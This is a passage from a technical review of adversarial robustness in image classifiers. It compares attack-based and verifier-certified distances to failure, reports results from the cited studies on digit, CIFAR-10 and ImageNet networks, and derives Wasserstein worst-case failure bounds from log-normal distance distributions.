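| | adversarial (PGD) | 0.046 | 0.010 | 51% | 47% |
| CIFAR-10, residual | ordinary | 0.004 | 0.000 | 12% | 19% |
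| | adversarial (one step) | 0.027 | 0.017 | 3% | 60% |
| Traffic signs, convolutional | adversarial (PGD) | 0.048 | none | 100% | 0% |

The networks rank differently if the gap is measured as a ratio instead of a difference. The medium digit network trained at 0.1 has the largest difference, 0.053, but its average upper bound is only 1.4 times its average certified radius. The convolutional CIFAR-10 network with PGD training has a slightly smaller difference, but its average upper bound is more than 5 times its average certified radius. The ratio matters more for the worst-case failure probability, because a factor of $r$ between the distance bounds acts like changing the transport budget by a factor of up to $r$. For comparison, Salman and colleagues' relaxations, which don't branch, left ratios of 1.5 to 5 on other digit networks.

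### What the averages hide

The smallest gap this experiment can record is one grid step, or 0.002. If the verifier proves a radius of 0.003 and finds a failure when searching within 0.005, the recorded gap is 0.002, even if the failing image is only 0.0031 from the original. Recording that image's distance would have narrowed many brackets without extra computation. The small digit network's gap of 0.002 is the minimum, so the verifier resolved almost every query it needed to.

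The 0.004 on the residual CIFAR-10 network is also the minimum, but it is much less informative. The average certified radius there rounds to zero, so at most about one in eight of the solved inputs has a certified radius of 1/255 or more. Most of the others have a bracket from 0 to 1/255. These inputs have $l(x) = 0$, so they are unresolved in the sense used here, although only 19% are marked blank in the table. A finer grid might give many of them a positive radius.

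Leaving out the blank inputs makes the average gap too small, because the verifier found out least about them. On the convolutional CIFAR-10 network with ordinary training, a separate PGD attack at 8/255 left only 0.4% of test images correctly classified, so nearly every blank input has a bracket from 0 to at most 0.031. Counting the blank inputs at that full width would raise the average gap from 0.007 to about 0.012. The blank inputs' brackets can't be capped this way for the two adversarially trained versions, because PGD at 8/255 left 33% and 36% of all images correctly classified, and about half the inputs are blank.

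Even the zeros in the last column need careful interpretation. An appendix lists 16 test images on which every query failed for the medium digit network trained at 0.1, which has the gap of 0.053. The 99% figure for open inputs covers only the other 84 images.

Queries also failed for different reasons on different datasets. On the convolutional CIFAR-10 network with ordinary training, 61 queries ran out of time and 5,189 ended in other errors, probably for lack of memory. The average query lasted 47 seconds, so the one-hour limit hardly mattered, and a card with more memory might have settled many of these queries. The CIFAR-10 shares are therefore a poor guide to what α,β-CROWN can do on current hardware. On the seven-layer traffic-sign network with PGD training, 1,169 queries ran out of time and none ended in another error, so that network needs a faster verifier or much more time.

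### Why adversarial training makes proofs harder

PGD training raised the average certified radius of the small fully connected digit network from 0.031 to 0.268. It also raised the number of timed-out queries from 3 to 178, even though one might expect proofs to be easier when inputs are farther from failure.

A rough model explains why they don't. Suppose the margin at $x$ is $m$, the smallest margin in the ball falls by $s$ for each unit of radius, and the relaxation adds an error of $e$ per unit. Then

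$$d = \frac{m}{s}, \qquad l = \frac{m}{s+e}, \qquad \frac{d}{l} = 1 + \frac{e}{s}$$

The two-ReLU network with the triangle relaxation has $m = 1$, $s = 2$ and $e = 1$, which gives the earlier true distance of 1/2 and certified radius of 1/3. Adversarial training reduces $s$ because it penalises low margins at the points an attack finds, but it doesn't act on $e$ directly. If $s$ fell from 2 to 0.5 and $e$ stayed at 1, the true distance would quadruple to 2 while the certified radius would only double to 2/3. The ratio between them would grow from 1.5 to 3.

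In a real network $e$ isn't constant. Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen (2025), in *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, note that relaxations lose more precision as the radius grows and as the network gets deeper. A larger ball also makes more ReLUs unstable, which slows complete verifiers. To certify a radius of 0.268, a verifier has to cover a ball almost nine times as wide as one of radius 0.031.

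In one exception to this pattern, a smaller traffic-sign network had an average gap of 0.005 with both ordinary and PGD training, although the share of open inputs rose from 25% to 67%.

### What certified training buys and costs

Certified training includes $e$ in the training loss. The usual method, interval bound propagation, runs interval arithmetic through the network during training and penalises the resulting bound on the margin. The network learns weights for which even crude bounds are fairly tight.

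On the small convolutional digit network in the table, for example, certified training with a related method called DiffAI cut the average gap to 0.006, half the gap from ordinary training and a sixth of the gap from adversarial training. Verification took 160 GPU-hours, compared with 1,957 for the adversarially trained version. But the adversarially trained version is more robust on average. Its mean certified radius is 0.159, which exceeds the DiffAI version's mean upper bound of about 0.155. It also has higher clean accuracy, 98.9% against 97.7%.

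Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) report the best recent certified figures for ReLU networks in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, and they also ran AutoAttack on the same models. They train a seven-layer convolutional teacher on PGD examples, then train a student with the same architecture to match the teacher's output probabilities on attacked images. An interval bound in the loss keeps the student verifiable, and they certify it with α,β-CROWN. All ε are ℓ∞ radii.

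| Dataset | ε | Teacher, clean | Teacher, AutoAttack | Student, clean | Student, AutoAttack | Student, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 0.1 | 99.47% | 98.97% | 99.25% | 98.55% | 98.53% |
| Digits | 0.3 | 99.43% | 93.83% | 98.85% | 94.64% | 93.98% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 88.67% | 72.41% | 79.21% | 68.39% | 65.08% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 73.55% | 41.99% | 53.69% | 36.69% | 35.84% |
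| TinyImageNet | 1/255 | 46.78% | 33.16% | 40.06% | 31.14% | 28.19% |

The student's true robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 lies between 35.84% and 36.69%, a range of less than one percentage point. Getting the range this narrow lowers clean accuracy by almost 20 points.

Melis and colleagues put the teachers' certified accuracy at about zero because α,β-CROWN certified none of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds each. With so few images, this result is statistically compatible with a certified share of up to about 26%. AutoAttack results also suggest that only about four in ten images could have been certified at all on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Still, none of this proves that the teacher is robust on any image.

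At ε = 0.3 on digits, the student is provably more robust than its teacher because its certified accuracy (93.98%) is higher than the teacher's accuracy under AutoAttack (93.83%). On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the evidence suggests that the teacher is more robust but doesn't prove it. The teacher would be no more robust than the student only if AutoAttack had missed failures on at least 5.3% of the test images.

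The weight on the interval bound controls the trade-off. When Melis and colleagues lowered it on TinyImageNet, clean accuracy and accuracy under AutoAttack both rose. Certified accuracy also rose at first, but collapsed as they lowered the weight further. At least within some range, a developer can therefore choose between a higher upper limit and a narrower bracket.

A rival method, CC-Dist, trains the student to copy the teacher's internal features instead of its outputs, and it ends up at a different point on this trade-off. In a comparison on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 with the same teacher and verifier, CC-Dist had 69.97% accuracy under AutoAttack and 59.80% certified accuracy, a bracket of 10.2 points. Melis and colleagues' own method had 68.38% and 65.20%, a bracket of 3.2 points. The two brackets overlap, so these figures don't settle which student is more robust. They may also understate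 CC-Dist's performance, since its original results include a certified accuracy of 64.60% at this radius.

### The strongest models

Leaderboards for attacks and for certificates mostly list different networks. RobustBench's maintainers mostly focus on defences that improve robustness against attacks, but also accept certified models, they write in documentation that Ecosyste.ms reproduces. The table pairs attack and certificate figures for the same dataset, norm and radius where both exist.

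| Dataset and radius | Accuracy under attack | Certified accuracy | Same model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 71.1% (WideResNet-70-16) | 40.4% (SortNet) | no |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 36.7% (distilled student) | 35.8% | yes |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 108/255 | – | 55.8% (LipNeXt) | – |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.75 | – | 44.3% (HyCAS, smoothed) | – |
| ImageNet, ℓ2 1 | – | 22.4% (LipNeXt) | – |
| ImageNet, ℓ2 1.5 | – | 32.7% (HyCAS, smoothed) | – |
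| ImageNet, ℓ2 3 | 15.5% (one robust network) | – | – |

The 71.1% is for a 2023 model, the highest of the three entries in CodeSOTA's *Adversarial Robustness*. That list copies only part of RobustBench's ranking, so the record may be higher. SortNet is a network designed to have a Lipschitz constant of 1. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026), which introduced CC-Dist, omits 8/255 on CIFAR-10 from one comparison because Lipschitz-based methods have been the undisputed leaders at that setting.

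The 30.7-point difference between 71.1 and 40.4 mixes the uncertainty about each network with the real difference between the networks, so it isn't the gap, or the error of any attack or verifier.

For ImageNet, the radii don't match either. Scionis and colleagues attacked their networks at the standard ℓ2 radius of 3, while the certified results in the table stop at 1.5. A certified accuracy of 22.4% at radius 1 is not better than an accuracy of 15.5% under attack at radius 3, because the larger ball contains many more possible failures.

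Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) obtained the 22.4% in *LipNeXt* with a network of two billion parameters. Its weight matrices are orthogonal, so they preserve the length of every vector, and multiplying the layers' Lipschitz constants therefore loosens the bound only slightly. An earlier network of the same general type certified 14.2% at that radius. On 400 of the ImageNet classes, making the layers four times as wide also raised certified accuracy, from 22.9% to 30.0%.

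Hu and colleagues also report 41.2% certified accuracy on ImageNet at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255, but for a separately trained model, so the two certified figures don't belong on one curve. That model has a clean accuracy of 57.0%, compared with 41.0% for the one trained for radius 1. The certified figures also imply little about robustness under ℓ∞. For a 224 × 224 colour photograph, a certified ℓ2 radius of 1 guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of only two thirds of a brightness level.

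HyCAS, from *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026), certifies more ImageNet images than LipNeXt, and at a larger radius. Its certificates come from randomized smoothing and apply to the smoothed classifier, so an attack on the underlying network would not give the matching upper bound on an input's distance to failure.

### Transformers

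Lipschitz certificates take little computation for most architectures. According to *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a review of the field, a classifier with a known Lipschitz constant can certify an input by running the network once. Every standard layer has such a constant except attention, the central operation in a transformer. Attention multiplies its input by weights that depend on that input, so its output can change faster and faster as the input grows. Hu and colleagues avoided the problem by replacing attention with a simple shift of features between neighbouring image positions.

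Noise-based certificates apply to transformers, but the radii so far are small. *Revisiting Certified Defense with Differential Privacy on Vision Transformers* (2026) certifies a small CIFAR-10 transformer by adding noise inside the network. Adversarial training raised its certified accuracy by 8.3 points at a radius of 0.05 and by 10.7 points at 0.1. At 0.2 and above, certified accuracy was zero with or without adversarial training. Complete verifiers have similar trouble with transformers. In the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN proved fewer than two thirds of the transformer queries at an ℓ∞ radius of 1/255.

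None of these figures carries over to text classifiers, because a certified pixel radius has no direct counterpart in text. Text is discrete, so an attacker replaces, adds or deletes words, and the distance to failure is a number of edits or a distance between word representations.

### Which side is loose

A wide gap between the attack's upper bound and the verifier's lower bound doesn't show which bound is loose. Finding out requires narrowing the gap and seeing which bound moves.

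A better attack can show that the old upper bound was loose. Scionis and colleagues' ensembles did this under ℓ2, but under ℓ∞ they didn't beat AutoAttack on average at the standard radius. This is some evidence that AutoAttack's ℓ∞ figures are nearly right, although both sets of attacks could miss the same failures.

A better verifier can do the same for the lower bound. Maleki, Sidibomma and colleagues (2026), in *Cascading Robustness Verification*, studied a small digit network for which attacks put robust accuracy at no more than 48%. A verifier based on linear programs certified 14% of inputs, and one based on a semidefinite relaxation certified 22%. Running the linear verifier first and the semidefinite one only on the remaining inputs certified 36%. So at least 14 points of the 26-point gap between the semidefinite verifier and the attacks came from the verifier failing to certify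 robust inputs. This was partly because its bounds were loose and partly because its solver did not converge on some inputs. The combination also cut the running time from 156 minutes to 72.

Running a complete verifier for longer can raise the lower bound on an input's distance to failure or reduce the upper bound. If the extra time mostly yields proofs, the old certificates were loose. If it mostly finds failures, the attacks were missing them. The 2026 competition results provide a rough version of this test. α,β-CROWN solved 1,613 more queries than SuperSimple, the minimal entry that doesn't branch, and 89% of the additional answers were proofs.

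That favours the attacks, with some reservations. The count covers every benchmark in the main track, not just image classifiers, and the simpler entry may have failed on some networks for technical reasons. The balance also depends on the radii the benchmarks' designers chose, because fewer queries have counterexamples when the radius is small. The count excludes the queries that α,β-CROWN couldn't answer.

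Speeding up the verifier has the same effect as a longer run. Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen verify small groups of images together when the network processes them similarly. If the joint proof fails, their method removes the image that may have caused the failure and continues with the rest. On digit and CIFAR-10 networks, this cut the average analysis time from 13 hours to 5, and the method stayed complete.

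Planting failures in a network provides partial ground truth. In *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) chose random points near half of their training inputs and trained networks to misclassify those points by a small margin, while using adversarial training to make the networks resist attacks everywhere else. They discarded every planted point that a stronger attack could find, which left 206 hidden failures in 26 networks, including vision transformers.

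For these inputs, the attack bound is too high, because a failure exists within a radius where the attack found none. The exact distance is still unknown, since an even nearer failure may exist. The networks are artificial, so the benchmark doesn't measure how often attacks miss failures in ordinary ones. It does show that an adversarially trained network can still have a hidden nearby failure, which is a reason to be careful with attack bounds on networks trained against the same kind of attack.

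Planted failures test the lower bound too. In 2023, the verifier Marabou appeared to prove every query in a vision-transformer benchmark, and no other tool had a counterexample. The proofs were later found to be unsound because of a problem with an external solver. Zhou and colleagues' planted failures exposed further bugs in Marabou, NeuralSAT and α,β-CROWN. On a large network, the upper and lower bounds may therefore be close because the verifier is wrong rather than because the distance is well known.

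For the CIFAR-10 teacher at 8/255, the lower and upper bounds on robust accuracy are about zero and 42%. Most of this gap is probably due to the verifier's loose lower bound. Stronger ℓ∞ attacks have improved little on AutoAttack, and on the small adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks that Marro and Lombardi solved exactly, attack distances were only 3.6% too large on average. But those networks had at most 18,234 parameters, and an attack's error may differ on a network that no verifier can handle.

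## How distances to failure are distributed across inputs

Two networks can have the same average distance to failure, say 0.07, when every input of one is about 0.07 from failure and the other has a few inputs at 0.001 and the rest much farther away. A small transport budget can cause more failures in the second network. On small digit classifiers, a complete verifier can measure enough distances to show the whole distribution.

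### Twelve digit networks

Bosman and colleagues ran the same kind of ℓ∞ grid search on 12 fully connected ReLU networks with ordinary training. They used the first 100 training images and the first 100 test images of handwritten digits, again leaving out misclassified images. Nearly all distances were below 0.2. Timeouts and other errors widened the bracket for only 2.6% of the 2,301 measurements, so almost every certified radius is within one grid step (0.002) of the true distance. The table shows five of the networks, with results for training images before the slash and test images after it.

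| Network | Correct images | Smallest certified radius | Average certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| net | 99 / 99 | 0.013 / 0.005 | 0.042 / 0.038 |
| relu_4_1024 | 93 / 97 | 0.005 / 0.003 | 0.073 / 0.068 |
| net_256x4 | 98 / 99 | 0.001 / 0.011 | 0.072 / 0.067 |
| net_256x6 | 97 / 98 | 0.001 / 0.001 | 0.071 / 0.064 |
| nn | 80 / 76 | 0.001 / 0.001 | 0.030 / 0.027 |

(Another table in the same paper gives test averages of 0.073 for relu_4_1024 and 0.031 for nn.)

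The distributions on training and test images did not differ significantly for any of the 12 networks. Bosman and colleagues conclude that the training images are enough to analyse a network's robustness, which seems too strong. With just under 100 images on each side, a difference is significant only if the two curves are almost 20 percentage points apart at some radius. The average distance was also lower on the test images for ten of the 12 networks, equal for two and higher for none. All the networks share the same 200 images, so these test images may simply be harder. But a difference of a few per cent between training and test distances would fit the data as well as no difference.

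### What the log-normal test can detect

A quantity is log-normal if its logarithm follows a normal distribution. Most values then lie around the median, with a long tail of large values and almost nothing near zero. Bosman and colleagues could not reject a log-normal distribution of distances for 11 of the 12 networks, all except net_256x4. They tentatively suggest a link to earlier work that found near-log-normal gradients in ordinary training. Such a link could arise as in the formula for linear classifiers, which divides the margin by the size of the gradient, because the ratio of two independent log-normal quantities is also log-normal.

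They used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. If $F_n(\varepsilon)$ is the share of the $n$ images with a distance of at most ε, and $F(\varepsilon)$ is the share that the log-normal predicts, the test looks at the largest difference between them:

$$D = \sup_{\varepsilon} |F_n(\varepsilon) - F(\varepsilon)|$$

At the 5% significance level and with 100 images, the test rejects the log-normal if $D$ exceeds about 0.13. Even if all 12 distributions were exactly log-normal, 12 independent tests would produce at least one rejection 46% of the time, so the single rejection is weak evidence against the log-normal. The 11 passes don't confirm it either, since any distribution whose curve stays within a few percentage points of the log-normal's would usually pass too. The threshold of 0.13 also assumes a log-normal fixed in advance, and for one fitted to the same 100 images it should be about 0.09.

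The test is especially weak for the inputs closest to failure. A sample of 100 images contains, on average, one from the lowest 1% of the distribution, and 37% of such samples contain none. One image changes $F_n$ by only 0.01, however close to failure it is.

The network net_256x6 passed the test, yet its smallest distances are hard to reconcile with a log-normal. On the training images, the certified radii have an average of 0.071 and a standard deviation of 0.035. If distances followed a log-normal with these values, an image would have less than a one-in-a-billion chance of lying within 0.003 of failure. But the smallest certified radius is 0.001 in both the training and test sets, so each set almost certainly contains an image within 0.003 of failure. Even if the standard deviation of the logarithm were raised from 0.47 to 0.8, with the same median, the chance of finding such an image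 among 97 would still be less than 1%.

Bosman and colleagues also measured 400 further training images for five of the networks. The averages barely changed, but the test no longer supported a log-normal distribution. They attribute this to the test, which they call overly conservative for large samples and discrete data. This is partly plausible, because on net_256x2 the grid would put up to 6% of the images on a single value, and with 400 images the rejection threshold is only about 0.07. But a larger sample also makes real departures from a log-normal easier to detect, so the result may just as well mean that the distances are only roughly log-normal.

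All these tests used certified radii instead of exact distances. For the 12 networks this makes little difference in the middle of the distribution, but it matters near zero. An image with a certified radius of 0.001 may have a true distance of almost 0.003.

### Normal or log-normal

Liu, Miné and colleagues (2020) found in *Input Validation for Neural Networks via Local Robustness Verification* that the certified radii of correctly classified inputs often followed a normal distribution. Misclassified inputs had much smaller radii, measured to the nearest change of label. They therefore proposed computing each input's radius while the classifier is in use and rejecting inputs whose radius is suspiciously small.

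The two findings conflict less than they seem to. If a normal and a log-normal distribution both have net_256x6's average and standard deviation, their cumulative probabilities never differ by more than about 9 percentage points, so a test on 100 images could easily accept both. But their lower tails are very different. The normal puts about 4% of the images within 0.01 of failure, while the log-normal puts fewer than one in 10,000 there. The normal can't be exactly right, because it gives 2% of the images a negative distance.

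The verifiers differed too. Liu and colleagues found normal distributions using incomplete verification, whose error tends to grow with the distance. This error would shorten the long upper tail of a log-normal more than the rest, making the distribution look more symmetric.

### Other architectures and training methods

The log-normal distribution fits much worse outside the original 12 networks. The table shows the number of networks for which Bosman and colleagues could not reject the log-normal on test images. Networks labelled "robust" were trained on attacked images or, in one case, with certified training.

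| Networks | Training | Images per network | Log-normal not rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, fully connected | ordinary | 76–100 | 11 of 12 |
| | robust | 77–100 | 0 of 4 |
| Digits, convolutional | ordinary | 93–100 | 0 of 2 |
| | robust | 84–100 | 1 of 4 |
| Traffic signs, fully connected | ordinary | 84–89 | 0 of 2 |
| | robust | 66–78 | 3 of 4 |
| CIFAR-10 | ordinary | 40–59 | 1 of 3 |
| | robust | 17–25 | 4 of 5 |
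| Traffic signs, convolutional | both | 86–96 | test not applicable (5) |

The CIFAR-10 passes are almost no evidence of a log-normal distribution, because with 20 images the test rejects only when $D$ reaches about 0.29. The one ordinary CIFAR-10 network that passed has an average certified radius that rounds to zero, and a log-normal distribution can't include zeros. For this reason, Bosman and colleagues marked the test as invalid for the traffic-sign networks in the last row.

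On the convolutional networks, the gap between the bounds is often so wide that a pass or a failure depends as much on the verifier as on the network. The failures on fully connected digit networks are more informative because the bounds there are close together. After training on PGD examples with a radius of 0.3, the two networks had average certified radii of 0.27 and 0.29 on test images, but the smallest was 0.007 for both. This suggests that most distances are near the training radius and a few are much closer to zero, whereas a log-normal distribution has its long tail towards large values.

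### Curves that cross

On the training images, relu_4_1024 has a much larger average distance to failure than net, but it is less robust at ε = 0.012, where 93% of the images it classifies correctly are robust, against 100% for net. At ε = 0.04 it is more robust, with 66% against 49%. Both differences are larger than chance would usually produce with samples of this size. The order still reverses if misclassified images count as failures, with relu_4_1024 at 86% against 99% for net at ε = 0.012, and 61% against 49% at ε = 0.04.

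A benchmark at 0.012 would therefore rank net higher, and one at 0.04 would rank relu_4_1024 higher. The perfect score for net depends on the sample, since one of its test images has a certified radius of only 0.005. relu_4_1024 is also more robust than net_256x6 below 0.06 but less robust from 0.08 upwards. Its curve doesn't cross the one for nn, because relu_4_1024 is more robust than nn at every radius.

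### Whether the same images are fragile everywhere

If the same images were fragile for every network, distances from a small network that a solver can handle would help to find the fragile inputs of a large one. Bosman and colleagues compared how images rank by distance in different networks, using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings are identical and 0 if they are unrelated. Over all 66 pairs of networks, the average correlation was 0.55 on training images and 0.39 on test images.

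The correlation tends to be higher for similar architectures. It reached 0.82 on training images for two six-layer networks that differ only in width. For net and relu_4_1024, it was 0.18 on training images and 0.13 on test images. It was lower on test images than on training images for 61 of the 66 pairs, sometimes by a lot. For relu_9_200 and relu_3_50, it fell from 0.74 to 0.27. All 12 networks learned from the same training images, which may have made their distances on those images more alike.

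A correlation of 0.39 is too weak to justify using one network's distances in place of another's. Even when small networks do the same task, they differ considerably in which inputs are close to failure.

### The parts of the distribution that matter

Three features of the distribution matter most for the worst-case failure probability $p(\theta)$. The clean error determines where $p(\theta)$ starts, the lower tail determines how steeply it rises, and the average distance determines where it reaches 1.

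Training can raise both a network's error rate and its average certified radius. Ordinary training gave relu_4_1024 an error of 5.5% on the training data and an average certified radius of 0.073 on correctly classified training images. PGD training raised the error to 22% and the average radius to 0.290. With misclassified images counted as zero, the averages are about 0.07 and 0.23. The ordinary network fails less often when there is no shift, but an adversary with a budget slightly above 0.07 can make it fail every time. The same budget is not enough to do this to the PGD-trained network.

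The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test mostly measures the fit in the middle of the distribution, which has little influence on $p(\theta)$ at small budgets. The lower tail matters more, but overestimating the distances of a share $q$ of the inputs lowers $p(\theta)$ by at most $q$. In the worst case, the true distances are all zero and these inputs add $q$ to the failure probability. Even if the adversary spends the whole budget on the other inputs, they contribute no more than the original estimate of $p(\theta)$. An error in the lowest 1% of distances therefore changes the result by at most one percentage point, which is negligible if a 10% failure rate is acceptable but may be decisive if the limit is 1%.

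### Summaries of the lower tail

Kielhöfer, Bosman and colleagues, in *Robustness Margin*, propose summarising a network by a low quantile of its distances. For a permitted error σ, usually 5%, the robustness margin $\varepsilon_\sigma$ is the radius that satisfies

$$P(d < \varepsilon_\sigma) = \sigma$$

among correctly classified inputs. The user chooses an acceptable share of failures instead of a perturbation size, which the paper argues is easier for people who aren't experts in verification. By this measure, net and relu_4_1024 tie at 5%, although their average distances differ by a factor of 1.7.

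The margin isn't enough to compute $p(\theta)$. It excludes misclassified inputs, so the clean error has to come from elsewhere, and it doesn't show how far the inputs below the quantile are from failure. For example, two networks could both have no clean error and a 5% quantile of 0.013. If the lowest 5% of distances are all 0.012 in one network and 0.001 in the other, raising the failure probability to 5% takes a budget of 0.0006 for the first and 0.00005 for the second.

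Two methods give a confidence interval for the margin. The distribution-free method sorts the distances and uses two of them as the interval's endpoints. With 100 images and σ = 5%, the 95% interval runs from the second smallest distance to the eleventh smallest. The log-normal method takes the logarithms of the distances, estimates their mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$, and computes the 5% quantile as $e^{\mu - 1.645s}$, with an interval around it. Kielhöfer and colleagues found that reliably identifying which of two networks has the larger margin takes about 100 images with the log-normal method and at least 200 with the distribution-free method.

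Kielhöfer's earlier thesis, *Robustness Measure for Deep Neural Networks* (2024), gives reason to distrust the log-normal method, which needs fewer images. It compares 100 log-normal estimates, each from a different set of about 30 images, with a distribution-free interval from about 1,000 images.

| Network | 5% quantile, about 1,000 images | Average log-normal interval, about 30 images | Intervals that overlap | Running time, hours |
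|---|---|---|---|---|
| net | 0.009–0.017 | 0.010–0.017 | 95 of 100 | 4,049 against 30 |
| net_256x4 | 0.017–0.025 | 0.017–0.031 | 81 of 100 | 9,631 against 62 |
| relu_4_1024 | 0.007–0.015 | 0.010–0.022 | 86 of 100 | 10,792 against 58 |

Kielhöfer concluded that the distributions are only approximately log-normal. The log-normal intervals for the last two networks also tend to be too high, which makes the most fragile inputs look safer than they are. This bias is consistent with the surprisingly small minimum distances on net_256x6, though the thesis's statistical assumptions about the median may explain part of it.

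The later paper is more favourable to the log-normal, but its accuracy check is lenient. The check passes if the range covered by 1,000 repeated intervals includes the right answer, even if many of the individual intervals miss it. The two works' findings on net_256x4 also conflict. The thesis's intervals put its 5% quantile above those of the other two networks, while the later paper describes it as the least robust of the three.

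Bounding lower quantiles requires far more data. Without assuming a shape for the distribution, it takes about 300 images for the smallest measured distance to be a 95% lower confidence limit on the 1% quantile, and about 3,000 for the 0.1% quantile. At roughly 11 hours per image for relu_4_1024, a network that classifies handwritten digits, those measurements would take about 3,300 and 33,000 hours.

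## When the Wasserstein failure bound is informative and when it is vacuous

If the distances to failure are roughly log-normal, their mean and spread are enough to calculate the whole curve $p(\theta)$. We can then use the curve to find how small the transport budget must be to keep the worst-case failure probability acceptable.

### A formula for log-normal distances

Suppose the logarithm of the distance to failure follows a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and the classifier makes no errors on the test data. The mean distance is then $m = e^{\mu + \sigma^2/2}$. By the greedy theorem that Chen and colleagues state, the adversary moves every input that is closer to failure than some cutoff $t$. Write $z = (\ln t - \mu)/\sigma$, and let Φ be the standard normal distribution function. The share of inputs below the cutoff is $\Phi(z)$, and moving them takes a budget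 of

$$\int_0^t s\,f(s)\,ds = m\,\Phi(z - \sigma)$$

where $f$ is the density of the distances. (Weighting a log-normal density by distance raises the mean of the logarithm by σ² and leaves its spread unchanged.) The adversary spends the whole budget, so this equals θ. Solving for $z$ gives

$$p(\theta) = \Phi\!\left(\sigma + \Phi^{-1}(\theta/m)\right) \qquad \text{for } 0 < \theta < m$$

and $p(\theta) = 1$ from $\theta = m$ onwards. Only the ratio of the budget to the mean distance matters, so a network whose distances are all twice as large can absorb twice the shift.

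The table assumes a mean distance to failure of 0.05, which is about 13 brightness levels in ℓ∞. The last column gives the failure bound when a verifier certifies half of each distance. By the factor-$k$ rule, this has the same effect as doubling θ.

| θ | All distances equal (σ = 0) | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 0.5, ceiling from half the distances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 2% | 6% | 15% | 11% |
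| 0.01 | 20% | 37% | 56% | 60% |
| 0.025 | 50% | 69% | 84% | 100% |

Uneven distances help the adversary. With σ = 0.5 and θ = 0.001, the cutoff is 0.020, and the inputs that move travel 0.017 on average, a third of the mean distance. The adversary can therefore move three times as many inputs with the same θ as it could if every distance equaled the mean.

Turned around, the formula gives the largest budget that keeps the failure probability at or below a chosen level τ:

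$$\theta = m\,\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(\tau) - \sigma\right)$$

For the network with σ = 0.5, keeping failures to 10% allows a budget of 0.0019, or half a brightness level on average. Keeping them to 1% allows 0.00012, about a thirtieth of a level. To stay at 10% with θ = 0.01, the network would need a mean distance of 0.27.

A clean error of $e$ adds inputs at distance zero. If $m$ and σ now describe the correctly classified inputs only, the formula becomes

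$$p(\theta) = e + (1-e)\,\Phi\!\left(\sigma + \Phi^{-1}\!\left(\frac{\theta}{(1-e)\,m}\right)\right)$$

A clean error of 5% raises the σ = 0.5 figures from 6% to 11% at θ = 0.001 and from 37% to 41% at θ = 0.01.

### The formula on digit networks

Bosman and colleagues report the mean and standard deviation of the certified radii for five of their fully connected digit networks. For a log-normal distribution with mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$, $\sigma^2 = \ln(1 + s^2/m^2)$. The table shows the formula applied to four of the networks, with training images used for both the distances and the clean error.

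| Network | Clean error | $m$ | σ | $p(0.001)$ | $p(0.01)$ | $p(0.025)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| net_256x4 | 0.9% | 0.072 | 0.46 | 5% | 27% | 53% |
| net_256x2 | 0.5% | 0.037 | 0.39 | 7% | 42% | 80% |
| relu_9_200 | 4.3% | 0.072 | 0.50 | 9% | 32% | 58% |
| nn | 25.5% | 0.030 | 0.66 | 37% | 78% | 100% |

The most accurate of the four networks, net_256x2, does better than relu_9_200 at the smallest budget. It does worse at the other two because its inputs are, on average, only half as far from failure. A better verifier could lower these bounds only slightly, because the certified radii are already close to the true distances.

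The log-normal shape is a rougher assumption because it can miss a few images very near failure. A resulting error of one percentage point matters little for the last two columns but more for the 5% in the first row.

### What unresolved inputs do to the ceiling

For CIFAR-10 networks, the ceiling depends mostly on how many inputs the verifier leaves unresolved. Bosman and colleagues' convolutional network with PGD training classifies 59.3% of test images correctly, and for 47% of the correct ones their verifier finished no query at any radius. Unresolved inputs count as failures at any positive θ, however small, so the ceiling there is at least

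$$0.407 + 0.593 \times 0.47 \approx 0.69$$

The 47% comes from only about 50 images, so sampling error alone could put this starting point anywhere between roughly 61% and 77%.

The ceiling also rises quickly from there. The other inputs have an average certified radius of 0.010, so the average over the whole test set, counting zeros, is about 0.003. The ceiling is 100% for any budget at or above that average.

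PGD results for the same network give a floor. At a radius of 4/255, PGD lowers accuracy from 59.3% to 47.2%, so it found failures within 0.0157 for 12.1% of the images. At 8/255, accuracy falls to 35.7%, so it found failures within 0.0314 for another 11.5%. The following table shows the results of the greedy calculation with these figures, along with results for the same architecture with ordinary training. That version has a clean error of 35%, and PGD lowers its accuracy to 3.0% at 4/255 and 0.4% at 8/255.

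| Training | θ | Floor | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.001 | 41% | 100% |
| | 0.01 | 98% | 100% |
| PGD | 0.001 | 47% | at least 79% |
| | 0.01 | 64% | 100% |

Attack results at more radii would raise the floors, because this calculation uses 0.0157 as the distance to failure even for an image whose nearest failure may be at 0.002.

### Whether a better verifier could help

A user who can accept a failure probability of at most τ should check the floor first. If it is above τ, no verifier can prove that the worst case is within τ, because the attack has found a distribution inside the ball on which the classifier fails more often. The user then needs a different classifier, a smaller θ or another definition of distance. The ordinary CIFAR-10 network is in this position at θ = 0.01, where a perfect verifier could lower the ceiling by at most two percentage points.

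If the ceiling is at or below τ, the classifier meets the requirement for every distribution in the ball. If τ lies between the lower bound and the ceiling, the question is open. This is the case for the PGD-trained network at θ = 0.001 and τ = 60%, where a better verifier might prove that the network meets the requirement, or a better attack might show that it doesn't. At τ = 40%, more verification would not help, because the clean error alone is 40.7%.

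A failure bound can be uninformative even below 100%. Guessing at random among ten classes fails 90% of the time on any images, so a bound above 90% guarantees less than random guessing does.

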